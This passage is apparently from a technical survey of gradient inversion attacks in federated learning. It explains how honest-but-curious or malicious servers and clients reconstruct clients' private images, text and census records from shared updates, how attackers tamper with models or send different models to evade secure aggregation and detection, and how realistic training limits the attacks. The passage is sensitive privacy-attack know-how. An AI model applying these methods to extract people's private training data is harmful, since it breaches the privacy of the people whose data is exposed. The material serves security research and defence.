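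We divide by $B$ because the client averages over the batch. Once the server has a candidate, it can compute every term except the label, so it tries each class in turn. In a deeper network, the derivative of output $k$ with respect to the neuron's total replaces $v_{kj}$, and the server can compute this derivative from its own copy of the model.

Two classes could both fit only if their weights from the neuron were identical, which has probability zero for randomly drawn weights. A mixture of several images would fit a class only by coincidence. The test matters because subtracting a false candidate would introduce an error into every later step. In experiments on eight datasets, every recovered example had the correct label.

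### The link to erasure codes

Luby's LT codes (2002) solve a similar problem in communications. They are erasure codes, which let a receiver rebuild a message even if some transmitted pieces are lost. The sender combines random groups of message bits into check bits, each of which records whether its group has an odd or even number of ones. The receiver finds a check bit with only one message bit in its group, reads off that bit, removes it from all other groups and repeats. In the attack, the examples correspond to the message bits and the neurons to the check bits.

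The analogy helps because coding theorists know which group sizes keep the process going. In the ideal distribution, a share $1/B$ of the check bits covers one message bit and a share $1/(i(i-1))$ covers $i$ of them for $i \geq 2$, so half cover two and a sixth cover three. In practice the process stalls easily with these sizes, so Luby's robust soliton distribution adds more groups of one and a cluster of larger groups. It recovers all $B$ bits with high probability from slightly more than $B$ check bits.

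This guarantee does not apply to the attack, because Luby's proof assumes random groups, while in a neural network the data and the weights determine which examples activate which neurons. The server cannot recover an example deep inside the hull until it has removed enough of the examples around it.

### What a passive server recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons and random weights. The table shows the average share of each batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered.

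| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Phone sensor readings (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's reported recovery rate of 94% to 100% for batches of up to 128 holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other datasets. On ImageNet, the share recovered fell abruptly from nearly everything to about a sixth when the batch size doubled from 128 to 256.

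The attack can start only because neurons differ so much in how often they fire. Most images resemble the average image to some extent, so a neuron whose weights point in the same direction as the average fires for almost every image, while one that points the opposite way fires only for unusual images. In one batch of 256 images, the server recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in five rounds, then got stuck with 61 recovered in total. The images it recovered first were darker and less typical than the rest. A client whose photograph looks unlike everyone else's is therefore at greater risk than the average recovery rate suggests.

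The attack requires a single FedSGD gradient and a fully connected ReLU layer that receives the input directly, so it does not apply to a network that begins with convolutions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg for future work. They obtained these results with 64-bit arithmetic and an untrained first layer, whereas a real client often computes in lower precision on a model that has trained for many rounds.

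### Setting the biases to help the attack

A malicious server can choose how many examples activate each neuron by changing the first layer's biases, since a neuron with a lower bias activates on fewer examples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi draw a target number of examples $d_j$ for each neuron from the robust soliton distribution and set the bias to match it.

Their Soliton-Free method does this without any data. It assumes that the input values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are nearly independent, so that a neuron's weighted sum roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ that the server can work out from the weights. The bias is then

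$$b_j = -\mu_j - \sigma_j\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{B}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For a neuron to fire for 3 images out of 300, for instance, its threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Soliton-Data replaces the assumption with one batch of similar data. It ranks these examples by their weighted sums and puts the threshold just below the top $d_j$.

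From a batch of 300 ImageNet photographs, a passive server recovered 12% and Soliton-Free recovered 98%. On the phone sensor data, which fits the assumption about the inputs badly, Soliton-Free recovered only 11% of a batch of 300, while Soliton-Data recovered whole batches of up to 512.

### Splitting the gradient into factors

The cascade needs neurons that only one example activates. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, had already recovered whole batches without this requirement. They use the fact that a layer's weight gradient $G$ is a product of two matrices:

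$$G = E X^{\top}$$

Each column of $X$ is one of the $B$ inputs, and the entry $E_{ji}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with neuron $j$'s total for input $i$. Every row of $G$ is therefore a weighted sum of the same $B$ inputs. Standard linear algebra can find $B$ and factor $G$ as $UV$, where $U$ and $V$ have the same sizes as $E$ and $X^{\top}$. But many pairs of factors have the same product, so the server's pair usually differs from the true one. An unknown $B \times B$ matrix $M$ relates the two pairs, with $E = UM$ and $X^{\top} = M^{-1}V$, so the server can recover the whole batch by finding $M$.

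The server can use the zeros that ReLU produces to find the columns of $M$. In an untrained network, each input leaves about half of the neurons inactive, so about half of the entries in each column of $E$ are zero. $Um$ therefore has many zeros if $m$ is a correct column of $M$, and far fewer if $m$ is wrong, because $Um$ then mixes several columns of $E$. SPEAR chooses $B-1$ neurons at random and solves for the $m$ that makes $Um$ zero at all of them. If some input leaves all those neurons inactive, this $m$ is the correct column for that input up to scale, which the bias gradients supply. If not, $Um$ usually has too few zeros and the server discards $m$.

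A particular input leaves $B-1$ random neurons inactive with probability $1/2^{B-1}$, so each additional input in the batch roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 attempts on average. With 200 neurons per layer and a limit of two billion attempts, SPEAR recovered 99% of batches of 20 but only 63% of batches of 24.

Within that range the results are essentially perfect. On batches of 20 ImageNet pictures at 256×256 pixels, SPEAR reached a PSNR of 124 decibels, compared with 19.6 for Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. SPEAR used no labels or assumptions about what images look like. Dimitrov and colleagues also combined the two methods, using a rough reconstruction from gradient matching to guess which neurons each image leaves inactive. In a small test, this recovered all ten batches of 50 and six of ten batches of 100.

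*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random attempts with a search for unit vectors $m$ that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $Um$, because this sum tends to be smallest when many entries are zero. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and methods for it scale much better with the batch size. The limit now depends mostly on the width of the layer.

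| Neurons in the layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 77% |

Bakarsky and colleagues describe their method as a tenfold improvement over SPEAR, which is limited to batches of about 25, but by their own figures the improvement appears to be six to eight times. The method also worked with multiple local steps. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered 92% of batches of 150 after 15 FedAvg passes, although this figure includes very good reconstructions that were not exact.

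Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi present their cascade attack as an advance on SPEAR++. It probably is one on ImageNet, but the comparison is less clear on CIFAR-10, the dataset that Bakarsky and colleagues used. With 1,000 neurons, both attacks recover almost everything at a batch size of about 64. SPEAR++ recovered 41% of batches of 100 in full, while the cascade recovered an average of 67% of the images in batches of 128. Neither attack is clearly better on this dataset, because the first figure is a share of whole batches and the second is a share of images.

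If the layer is not the first in the network, SPEAR and SPEAR++ recover only the features that enter it. On VGG-16, SPEAR recovered these features almost perfectly, but the server still had to search for the images and recovered them only approximately.

### Narrowing the search with an affine constraint

The same algebra can help a search even when it cannot finish the job. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, start from the ratio of weight gradients to bias gradient. When several examples activate neuron $j$, the ratio is

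$$u_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad \alpha_{ji} = \frac{E_{ji}}{\sum_k E_{jk}}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{ji} = 1.$$

A mixture whose weights add to 1 is called an affine combination. In the two-example batch from the first section, the weights were −1 and 2. Because weights can be negative, the ratio often looks nothing like a real input. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi state the same identity, but use it only to explain why false candidates often fall outside the valid range of pixel values.

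Bouros and Liavas use the ratios to constrain the search. Without the division, the server knows only that the inputs lie in a $B$-dimensional space that passes through the origin. The ratios place them in a flat space with one dimension fewer, which need not pass through the origin. With three images, for example, the server knows the plane on which all three lie. The attack then matches gradients as usual, but either searches only inside this space (the hard version) or penalises images that leave it (the soft version). It applies similar constraints to later fully connected layers.

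The results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, with a three-layer ReLU network and batches of 64, the soft affine version reached an LPIPS of 0.21, where lower is better. The soft linear version, which does not use the division, reached 0.36, and Geiping and colleagues' method reached 0.48. But with batches of 16, the linear version did better than the affine one (0.08 against 0.16). With batches of 256, neither beat an older attack, the Cocktail Party Attack. Each figure is an average over only five batches.

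The constraint also seems poorly suited to noisy gradients, since dividing by a small bias gradient magnifies any noise in it. Bouros and Liavas reduce the problem by giving less weight to neurons with small bias gradients. In their tests on batches of 32, with gradients clipped and random noise added, the soft versions generally did better than the older attacks. Some images remained recognisable on the three-layer network when the noise was about as strong as the gradient. But the affine and linear versions performed much alike, so the extra constraint helped little under noise.

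### Testing words one at a time

Text suits exact recovery because a language model can receive only a limited number of different inputs. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table that the server also has. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this table to test every token in the vocabulary.

The test uses the attention layers, where a model combines information from different tokens. Each attention layer first multiplies the embeddings by weight matrices, and the gradient of such a matrix is again a product of inputs and errors. If the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions, the columns of the gradient normally span the same space as the embeddings of the client's tokens. The embeddings of tokens the client used therefore lie in this space, while those of other tokens almost certainly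 do not.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the client's text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Their linear combinations form a plane in which the third number is always twice the first plus the second. A token with embedding (1, 1, 1) fails this test, because its third number would have to be 3, so the client did not use it. If the text had a third token outside the plane, the three embeddings would span the whole space, and the test could not rule out any token in the vocabulary.

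Once the server knows which tokens appear, it still has to order them. In models that generate text from left to right, the input to the second attention layer at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. DAGER therefore builds each sentence one token at a time and keeps only the extensions that pass the same test on the second layer's gradient. For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the test on the first layer's gradient cut GPT-2's possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the test on the second layer's gradient identified the correct 32.

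Petrov and colleagues measured the results with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap between recovered and original words from 0 to 100. On LLaMa-2 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, DAGER scored at least 98 on three sets of short sentences, even in batches of 128, though each batch took more than two hours. On GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, the score on film reviews fell from 98 for batches of 32 to 3 for batches of 64. Larger models therefore reveal more text. DAGER was also weaker on models such as BERT, where every position depends on the whole sentence and the server has to try many combinations. It scored 37 with eight film reviews per batch.

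### Longer texts and noisy gradients

Two attacks from 2026 go beyond DAGER's limits but give up exactness. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets long texts in larger batches, where DAGER tends to merge texts that begin alike. It uses the attention gradients to shortlist likely tokens and assembles these into candidate sentences, partly guided by the language model's fluency scores. It then computes each candidate's gradient and picks the small set of sentences whose gradients together best match the client's. It did clearly better than DAGER on long film reviews in batches of 16 and still recovered some text from batches of 128. Li and Li claim no guarantee of recovery.

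Noise is a bigger problem for DAGER, because its test depends on tokens lying almost exactly in the right space. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) drops this yes-or-no test. It starts from random embeddings, gradually moves them closer to the spaces that the gradients of up to 15 layers reveal, and finally replaces each one with the nearest real token.

On Gemma 3 4B, a text-generating model, TIGER scored 99 and DAGER 94 on single sequences of 16 tokens without noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every gradient value reduced DAGER's score to 0 but TIGER's only to 97. With 100 times more noise, TIGER still scored 71 on single sequences, but only 19 on batches of eight.

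Kalikman and colleagues chose these noise levels because they barely affected the model's accuracy in a separate training test. Accuracy in that test stayed largely unaffected up to a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times the strongest noise they used against the attack. Clients could perhaps add that much noise with little loss of accuracy, but how much text TIGER would still recover is an open question.

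## What more can a dishonest server or client recover?

An honest-but-curious server works with the updates its clients send. A malicious server also chooses the weights at which clients compute those updates, so it can set up the model to keep examples apart. The cascade attack can do this by adjusting biases, while other attacks change weights throughout the network or add a layer to it. Dishonest clients never see each other's updates, but they receive the combined model and can influence it.

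### Making neurons fire rarely

If each of $B$ images activates a neuron independently with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one does, so that the neuron isolates it, is $Bp(1-p)^{B-1}$. For a batch of 100, this is about 37% at $p = 1/100$ and almost zero at $p = 1/2$. The most useful neurons for a dishonest server are therefore those that fire for about one image per batch.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) do this with "trap weights" in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. In each neuron of a fully connected layer, about half the weights are positive and half negative, and the server scales them so that the weighted sum of the inputs is usually negative. The neuron then activates only for an unusual image that is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative. The server needs a small amount of similar data, such as one batch.

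From batches of 100, the attack recovered about half of the ImageNet photographs and more than 65% of the film reviews. If images activated neurons independently, 1,000 neurons would isolate nearly the whole batch. The attack recovered fewer photographs than that, probably because some images activate many neurons and others almost none.

In a convolutional network, the server must also get the image to the fully connected layer intact. It sets the centre of a filter to 1 and the filter's other weights to 0, so that the filter copies its input. This works only if the pixel values are not negative, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Many systems shift pixel values so that their average is zero, and ReLU then erases about half of them.

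### Sorting a batch into bins

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) put an extra fully connected layer in front of the model. All its neurons have the same weights, so they measure the same property of an image, such as average brightness, but each has a different bias and therefore a different threshold. If exactly one image lies between two neighbouring thresholds, the two neurons' gradients differ only by that image's contribution, so the method does not need any neuron to fire for only one image.

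Suppose images have two pixels and the batch contains A = (0.2, 0.4), B = (0.6, 0.4) and C = (0.9, 0.7), with average brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The server gives every neuron the same outgoing weights, so each image has the same error at every neuron it activates. Let this error be 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

| Neuron | Threshold | Activated by | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
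| 1 | 0.2 | A, B, C | (2.3, 1.9) | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | B, C | (2.1, 1.5) | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | C | (0.9, 0.7) | 1 |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves (0.2, 0.4) and 1, and dividing the pair by 1 gives A. Subtracting the third row from the second leaves (1.2, 0.8) and 2, and dividing the pair by 2 gives B. The third row gives C directly. The method also avoids the convex-hull limit, because an image in the middle of the batch can be the only one between two thresholds.

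The server sets the thresholds so that each bin should receive an equal share of images. For this it needs to know only how brightness is distributed, which it can estimate from a little similar data. Fowl and colleagues' formula for the share of a batch of $n$ images that $k$ bins isolate simplifies to

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{(n+k-1)(n+k-2)}.$$

With 156 bins and 64 images, the formula gives a share of just over 50%. If the images fell independently into equally likely bins, the share would be about 67%. The lower figure seems more accurate, because *ARES* uses the same formula and reports measured rates that differed from its predictions by 3.5% on average.

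For very large batches, the server can try to recover a single image by setting two thresholds so close together that, on average, one image falls between them. In a batch of 4,096, the chance that exactly one does is again about 37%.

### Magnifying one example

In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) instead leave the examples mixed together but make one dominate the gradient. Under the cross-entropy loss, an image contributes little if the model gives its correct class a high probability. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 for 99 images and 0.001 for the hundredth. The errors are then about 0.001 for each of the 99 and 0.999 for the hundredth, so the hundredth accounts for 91% of the total error. The server can treat the batch gradient as if it came from that image alone and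 apply ordinary gradient matching.

The server changes the last layer to lower the model's confidence in the target class. If several images belong to that class, the server uses a feature that distinguishes one of them. The attack recovers only one image per batch, but the batch size matters little. When *ARES* tested it on ImageNet, the recovered image had a PSNR of 12.7 decibels for batches of 32 and 12.5 for batches of 256, both poor. Boenisch and colleagues point out that the attack needs many updates from the same client, and a phone may not take part often enough.

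### Recovering activations first

Bins work best when images reach the fully connected layer directly, which in a convolutional network usually requires an extra layer. *ARES* keeps the network's architecture and puts the bins in an existing fully connected layer. The division then recovers each image's activations, the values that enter that layer, and the server still has to reconstruct the image from them.

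The difficulty is that there may be fewer activations than pixels, and ReLU has set some of them to zero. *ARES* relies on the fact that photographs compress well. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files also use, describes a photograph as a sum of wave patterns, most of which contribute almost nothing. The server therefore looks for an image that needs few patterns and explains the activations. If $\alpha$ is the list of pattern strengths and $h$ the activations, it solves

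$$\min_{\alpha}\; \|\alpha\|_1 + \|h - \mu A\alpha - \mu b\|_2,$$

where $A$ and $b$ describe the layers before the bins and $\mu$ approximates the effect of ReLU. The first term favours solutions with few non-zero strengths. To keep the approximation accurate, the server fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and makes the later ones copy their inputs.

*ARES* compared the attacks on a small network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. The table gives the average PSNR, in decibels, on ImageNet.

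| Attack | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 |
| Bins (Fowl and colleagues) | 16.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Trap weights (Boenisch and colleagues) | 12.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The first row is close to exact recovery, but the comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage because they had to use copying filters on pixels with negative values, whereas Fowl and colleagues designed their layer to receive the images directly. On this network, ARES isolated about as many images as the bins and reconstructed them much better. On fully connected networks it also isolated more images, because it uses a second layer to separate those that the first leaves mixed. Two layers of 1,024 neurons should isolate more than 80% of a batch of 384.

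The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows a mean squared error of about 0.25, which *ARES* equates with a PSNR of 54 decibels. That conversion holds for pixels between 0 and 255, but for pixels between 0 and 1 the same error gives a PSNR of only 6 decibels.

### Reconstructions that the server can verify

A person can usually tell a real photograph from a failed reconstruction, but a wrong row in a table of incomes may look as plausible as a correct one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lets the server identify which of its reconstructions are correct. The cascade identifies them by trying every possible label, which does not work when the target can be any number, such as an income.

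The attack also sorts records into slices between thresholds and subtracts neighbouring gradients. The difference for one slice is the sum of its records, each multiplied by its error. In the next round, the server draws new weights for the last layer, which changes the errors, and adds thresholds to divide the slice. It then checks whether the old sum is a combination of the new sums.

For example, suppose a slice contains the records (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1), with errors 2 and 1. The server sees their weighted sum, (7, 4, 1). In the next round the errors are 1 and 3. If the new thresholds fail to separate the records, the server sees (6, 7, 3). The old sum is not a multiple of this, so the server knows the slice still holds more than one record. If the thresholds do separate them, the server sees (3, 1, 0) and (3, 6, 3). The old sum is twice the first plus a third of the second, so the server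 knows the separation succeeded. It then recovers the two records by dividing these vectors by the matching differences in the bias gradients, 1 and 3. The test is reliable with probability 1 if no record in the slice is a linear combination of the others.

Diana and colleagues tested the attack on a client that computed a single gradient on all 2,048 of its census records in each round. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and had verified them all by the twelfth. The best earlier method needed 20 rounds, even with a setting that a real attacker could not know. After four rounds, the earlier method had recovered nearly 1,000 true records, but also about 430 false ones that the server could not tell from the true ones.

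The attack needs the same client to return with the same data about a dozen times, so it is more practical against hospitals than phones. The verification also becomes unreliable when clients take several local steps. In a test with 1,024 records, one pass over the data in batches of 512 and 30 rounds of attack, the server recovered about 804 correct records and 182 false ones. With five passes in batches of 128, it recovered about 259 correct records and 27 false ones.

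### Sending different models to different clients

Secure aggregation hides each client's update in a sum, but it does not guarantee that all clients received the same model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this. The server sends the target a working model and sends everyone else a model in which the neurons of some layer never fire. The other clients' weight gradients are then zero for that layer and the ones before it, so for those layers the sum is the target's update.

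A later attack, LOKI (2024), separates all the clients' data at once. Each client receives a model in which only its own few convolutional filters work, so different clients' data affects different parts of the gradient. *ARES* used the same method with 10 clients and reconstructed images at about 52 decibels from a combined batch of 640.

A single client cannot detect that the server has sent different models to different clients, because it sees only its own copy. Clients can detect it together by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any weight changes. They need to sign the hashes or exchange them by a route the server does not control. Clients can also build the hash into the random masks that hide their updates in secure aggregation. The masks then cancel only if everyone received the same model, and otherwise the server gets noise.

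Neither check helps if the server sends the same altered model to everyone. Sorting examples into bins still works when the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, but the server needs enough bins for all the clients' examples together.

### Could clients notice?

A client could inspect the model before training on it. The attacks leave different traces.

| Attack | Trace in the model |
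|---|---|
| Trap weights | Few in a fully connected network, copying filters in a convolutional one |
| Bins | An extra layer in most networks, many neurons with identical weights |
| Magnifying one example | Many zeros in the last layer |
| Silencing other clients | Many zero or negative weights |
| ARES | Copying filters, many neurons with identical weights |
| Verified records | Many neurons with identical weights, only positive weights in later layers |

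Researchers tend to judge their own attacks harder to detect than other people's. Fowl and colleagues argue that even manual inspection would be unlikely to reveal their layer, because the server can shuffle the bins and add neurons with random weights. Boenisch and colleagues reply that such a layer is inherently detectable, since many of its neurons have the same weights. They seem to be right about automatic checks, because a short program can search for duplicate weights even after the bins are shuffled. The layer is also large. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so 156 bins need about 23 million weights, roughly twice as many as a ResNet-18.

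*ARES* and the attack on tabular records avoid changing the architecture, which clients often agree on in advance, but they also give many neurons identical weights. Diana and colleagues note that a server could use a more realistic mixture of positive and negative weights in the later layers. They also describe a subtler approach, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), in which the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. The server hides how much the model magnifies the target's gradient and uses the decoder to recover the example.

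In practice, detecting a manipulated model depends on someone inspecting it, and Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the weights they receive without checking them. A client that takes part only once has no earlier model to compare with, and a malicious server can attack a few clients in a few rounds and otherwise behave normally. Checks are also of little use if the server's operator writes the client software. They make more sense in the case that Fowl and colleagues describe, where a company trains its own model through somebody else's federated learning platform and cannot change the code on the phones. The platform's operator could then inspect the models.

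### When the attacker is another client

A client can work out the combined update from two successive models, much as a server can work out a client's gradient from its new weights. If the client knows how the server weights the updates, it can also subtract its own contribution. With only two clients and plain averaging, this leaves exactly the other client's update. With more clients, it leaves a mixture of the others' updates, and the attacker cannot easily tell whose data it has reconstructed. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, since clients need to receive the combined model.

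*Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which dishonest clients magnify the gradients of other clients' examples. The attacker controls about 20% of the clients and, when the model has nearly finished training, sends poisoned updates that make it bad at one class. When an honest client then trains on an image of that class, the image's gradient dominates the combined update, and the attacker reconstructs the image from that update by gradient matching. The attacker cannot choose a victim or know when such an image is present, so it has to try every round.

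To get past robust aggregation, the attacker mixes the poisoned update with an ordinary one, in proportions that bring the result close to the previous round's combined update. The attack produced recognisable images under all four robust aggregation rules that Wei and colleagues tested. In tests without these rules, using ten clients and batches of 32 CIFAR-100 images, the reconstructions had a PSNR of about 10 to 11 decibels, compared with 5 to 6 for ordinary gradient matching. In some of the CIFAR-100 tests, the model's overall accuracy fell from about 70% to between 60% and 65%, which a server with enough test data could notice, although Wei and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy because accuracy barely changes.

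Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, study a single malicious client that sends harmful updates to slow training down, because images are easier to reconstruct from a poorly trained model. They tested this with ten clients on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Reversing the sign of the attacker's updates reduced the model's accuracy on digits from 81% to 48% and gave the lowest reconstruction errors.

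According to Yue and colleagues, standard defences can improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with no defence. One reason they give is that robust aggregation often discards some clients' updates, so the combined update mixes fewer people's data. In the extreme case, a rule called Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so the attacker sees a single client's update. The other reason is that both robust aggregation and the noise that clients add for differential privacy can slow training, which keeps the model in the state that leaks most.

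Robust aggregation generally helped an attacker who only observed or who planted a backdoor. When the attacker sent reversed updates, taking the median of the clients' updates protected the clothing pictures, but a rule that removes outliers made reconstruction easier while raising the model's accuracy. Stronger noise helped the attacker during the first 20 rounds but tended to hinder it later.

The reconstructions were also rough. At best, the average error per pixel was 0.29 on the digits and 0.33 on the clothing. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image would have errors of about 0.31 and 0.35. An improvement of 10% to 15% on such images is weak evidence that defences expose much more private data in practice. The reasons for the improvement are more persuasive, especially for rules that discard most of the updates.

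## How well do the attacks work in realistic training?

Many of the best reconstructions come from experiments in which the client computes a single gradient on a few small images, the network is untrained, and the server already knows the labels. These conditions make the attack easier. Real clients often train for many steps before sending an update, and they don't have to tell the server much about their data. Researchers disagree about how much a server could recover in that case, partly because they disagree about what real training looks like.

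### Four studies and their settings

In 2021, Huang and colleagues found that Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on the labels and the exact batch normalisation statistics of the client's batch, which a server may not have. When they withheld the statistics, the attack reconstructed a batch of 16 small photographs in less detail and could not produce a recognisable version of a single ImageNet picture.

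Wang, Hugh and Li (2024), in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, argued that servers in working systems receive only the total change in the weights after several training steps, never a gradient. They tested two attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker: a single client, the first round of training, and starting weights drawn from an unusually wide range. The better attack still recovered only one image from a batch of 16.

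Two papers at the same security conference in August 2025 reached opposite conclusions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested attacks on many networks, batch sizes and resolutions, and called the attacks "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, surveyed the training settings of federated learning projects, mostly in medicine. They found that batches usually hold 16 to 64 examples, that most projects use convolutional networks, and that clients commonly take either one step or one pass over their data per round. They also cite a review of 89 medical applications, only six of which used differential privacy. They then simulated 100 clients with settings like these and attacked them with a new method, FedLeak.

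| Study | Updates under attack | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One gradient on up to 32 small photographs | Average LPIPS of 0.45 for batches of 32, with labels and statistics known |
| Wang and colleagues | One or a few steps on up to 16 small images | One image recovered from a batch of 16 |
| Du and colleagues | Up to ten steps on batches of four or eight small photographs | LPIPS of 0.14 after ten steps |
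| Fan and colleagues | Up to 12 steps on batches of 16 medical images | PSNR of 13.6 decibels after 12 steps, with 20% of images recognisable |

These results are hard to compare by their LPIPS scores (lower is better). Du and colleagues treat any score above 0.1 as a failed reconstruction, while Huang and colleagues describe their reconstructions as visually similar to the originals even at an average of 0.45. LPIPS depends on the network that computes it and on the size of the images, so the two groups' scores may not be on the same scale. But a fixed limit of 0.1 is strict, and Du and colleagues did not check it by asking people what they could recognise.

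### Why FedLeak does better

Fan and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier attacks to the search. When they ran Zhao and colleagues' attack on single images, it stopped at a gradient distance of about 0.15 to 0.2. Adding noise to the true images, which changed each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, moved the gradient by less than 0.1. The search had therefore stopped too early, and the attack's noisy pictures were not alternative solutions with the same gradient. It is less clear that this argument holds for large batches, where a mixture of different images can produce nearly the same average gradient.

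FedLeak changes the search to match only the half of the gradient values with the largest magnitudes, and to check the slope a little further ahead before each step. To illustrate the second change, suppose a search minimises $x^2$ from $x = 0.5$ with a step size of 1. The slope is 1, so the search jumps to −0.5, where the slope is −1, and then jumps back. If the slope at −0.5 counts for 30% of the step, the combined slope is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and the search moves to 0.1 instead.

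On CIFAR-10, with a pretrained ResNet-10 and batches of 16, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 23.1 decibels, against 11.3 for the best of three earlier attacks. It worked much better when it matched only part of the gradient. With batches of 32, it reached 21.3 decibels when it matched half of the values and 15.1 when it matched all of them. Du and colleagues found something similar on GoogleNet, an older image classifier. Matching the gradient of one block, which has 2% of the network's weights, gave an LPIPS of 0.09, while matching the whole gradient gave 0.20 (lower is better).

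### What the server knows beforehand

Du and colleagues rank attacks by what they assume about the server.

| Level | What the server knows or does | How realistic they consider it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows the model, the update, and the number and size of the examples | Easily available |
| 1 | Knows general patterns, such as the smoothness of photographs | Easily available |
| 2 | Knows roughly what the client's data look like, and can train a generator on similar data | Sometimes possible |
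| 3 | Knows the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes | Usually unavailable |
| 4 | Knows the batch statistics | Clients need not send them |
| 5 | Tampers with the model | Too easy to detect |

Level 3 seems too strict. Fan and colleagues assume that the server knows the learning rate and batch size, which is reasonable wherever the server's operator also writes the training software.

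Whether the server has the batch statistics depends on what clients upload. A batch normalisation layer updates its stored averages by mixing in a fixed share of each new batch's statistics, often a tenth. If a client takes one step and uploads these averages with its weights, the server can work out the batch's exact statistics from the old and new averages. After many steps the averages mix many batches, and the server can no longer separate them. Clients can also withhold the averages, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

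Wang and colleagues found a related problem in the published code for Geiping and colleagues' attack and for Yin and colleagues' GradInversion. The code computed the client's gradient with the model in evaluation mode, in which batch normalisation uses stored averages, whereas a client that is training uses the statistics of its own batch. After this was corrected, Geiping and colleagues' attack recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets. The correction made little difference on pretrained networks, because the batch's statistics were already close to the stored averages. Even there, the attack recovered little more than a round red object or a four-legged animal.

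Missing labels seem to be a smaller obstacle. A batch of 16 images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 must contain repeated labels, and early methods could identify the classes present but not the number of images in each. Fan and colleagues estimate these numbers from the size of each class's gradient. On ImageNet, they inferred all the labels in batches of 32 and 92% in batches of 128. Without this step, FedLeak did one to two decibels worse. Repeated labels are rarer in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than in most real tasks. But FedLeak did slightly better when each client's images all belonged to one class (18.8 decibels) than when they came from five (17.7), perhaps because the server then had no labels to tell apart.

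### How several local steps hide the gradients

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and no bias, predicts $wx$ and uses the squared loss, so the gradient for an example is $(wx - y)x$. The weight starts at 0, and the client has two examples, one with input 2 and target 1 and the other with input 3 and target 2. At the starting weight their gradients are −2 and −6, which sum to −8.

If the client takes one step on each example with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.2. At this weight the second example's gradient is −4.2 instead of −6, so the second step moves the weight to 0.62. The server divides the change by the learning rate, reverses the sign and gets −6.2. If it then looks for two examples whose gradients at the starting weight add up to −6.2, it will reject the true ones, because theirs add up to −8.

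In general, the server sees only the sum in

$$w_U - w_0 = -\eta \sum_{u=0}^{U-1} \nabla L(w_u; b_u),$$

where $U$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b_u$ is the batch that the client used in step $u$, and $w_u$ is the weights at the start of that step. The client computes all but the first gradient at weights that the server never sees.

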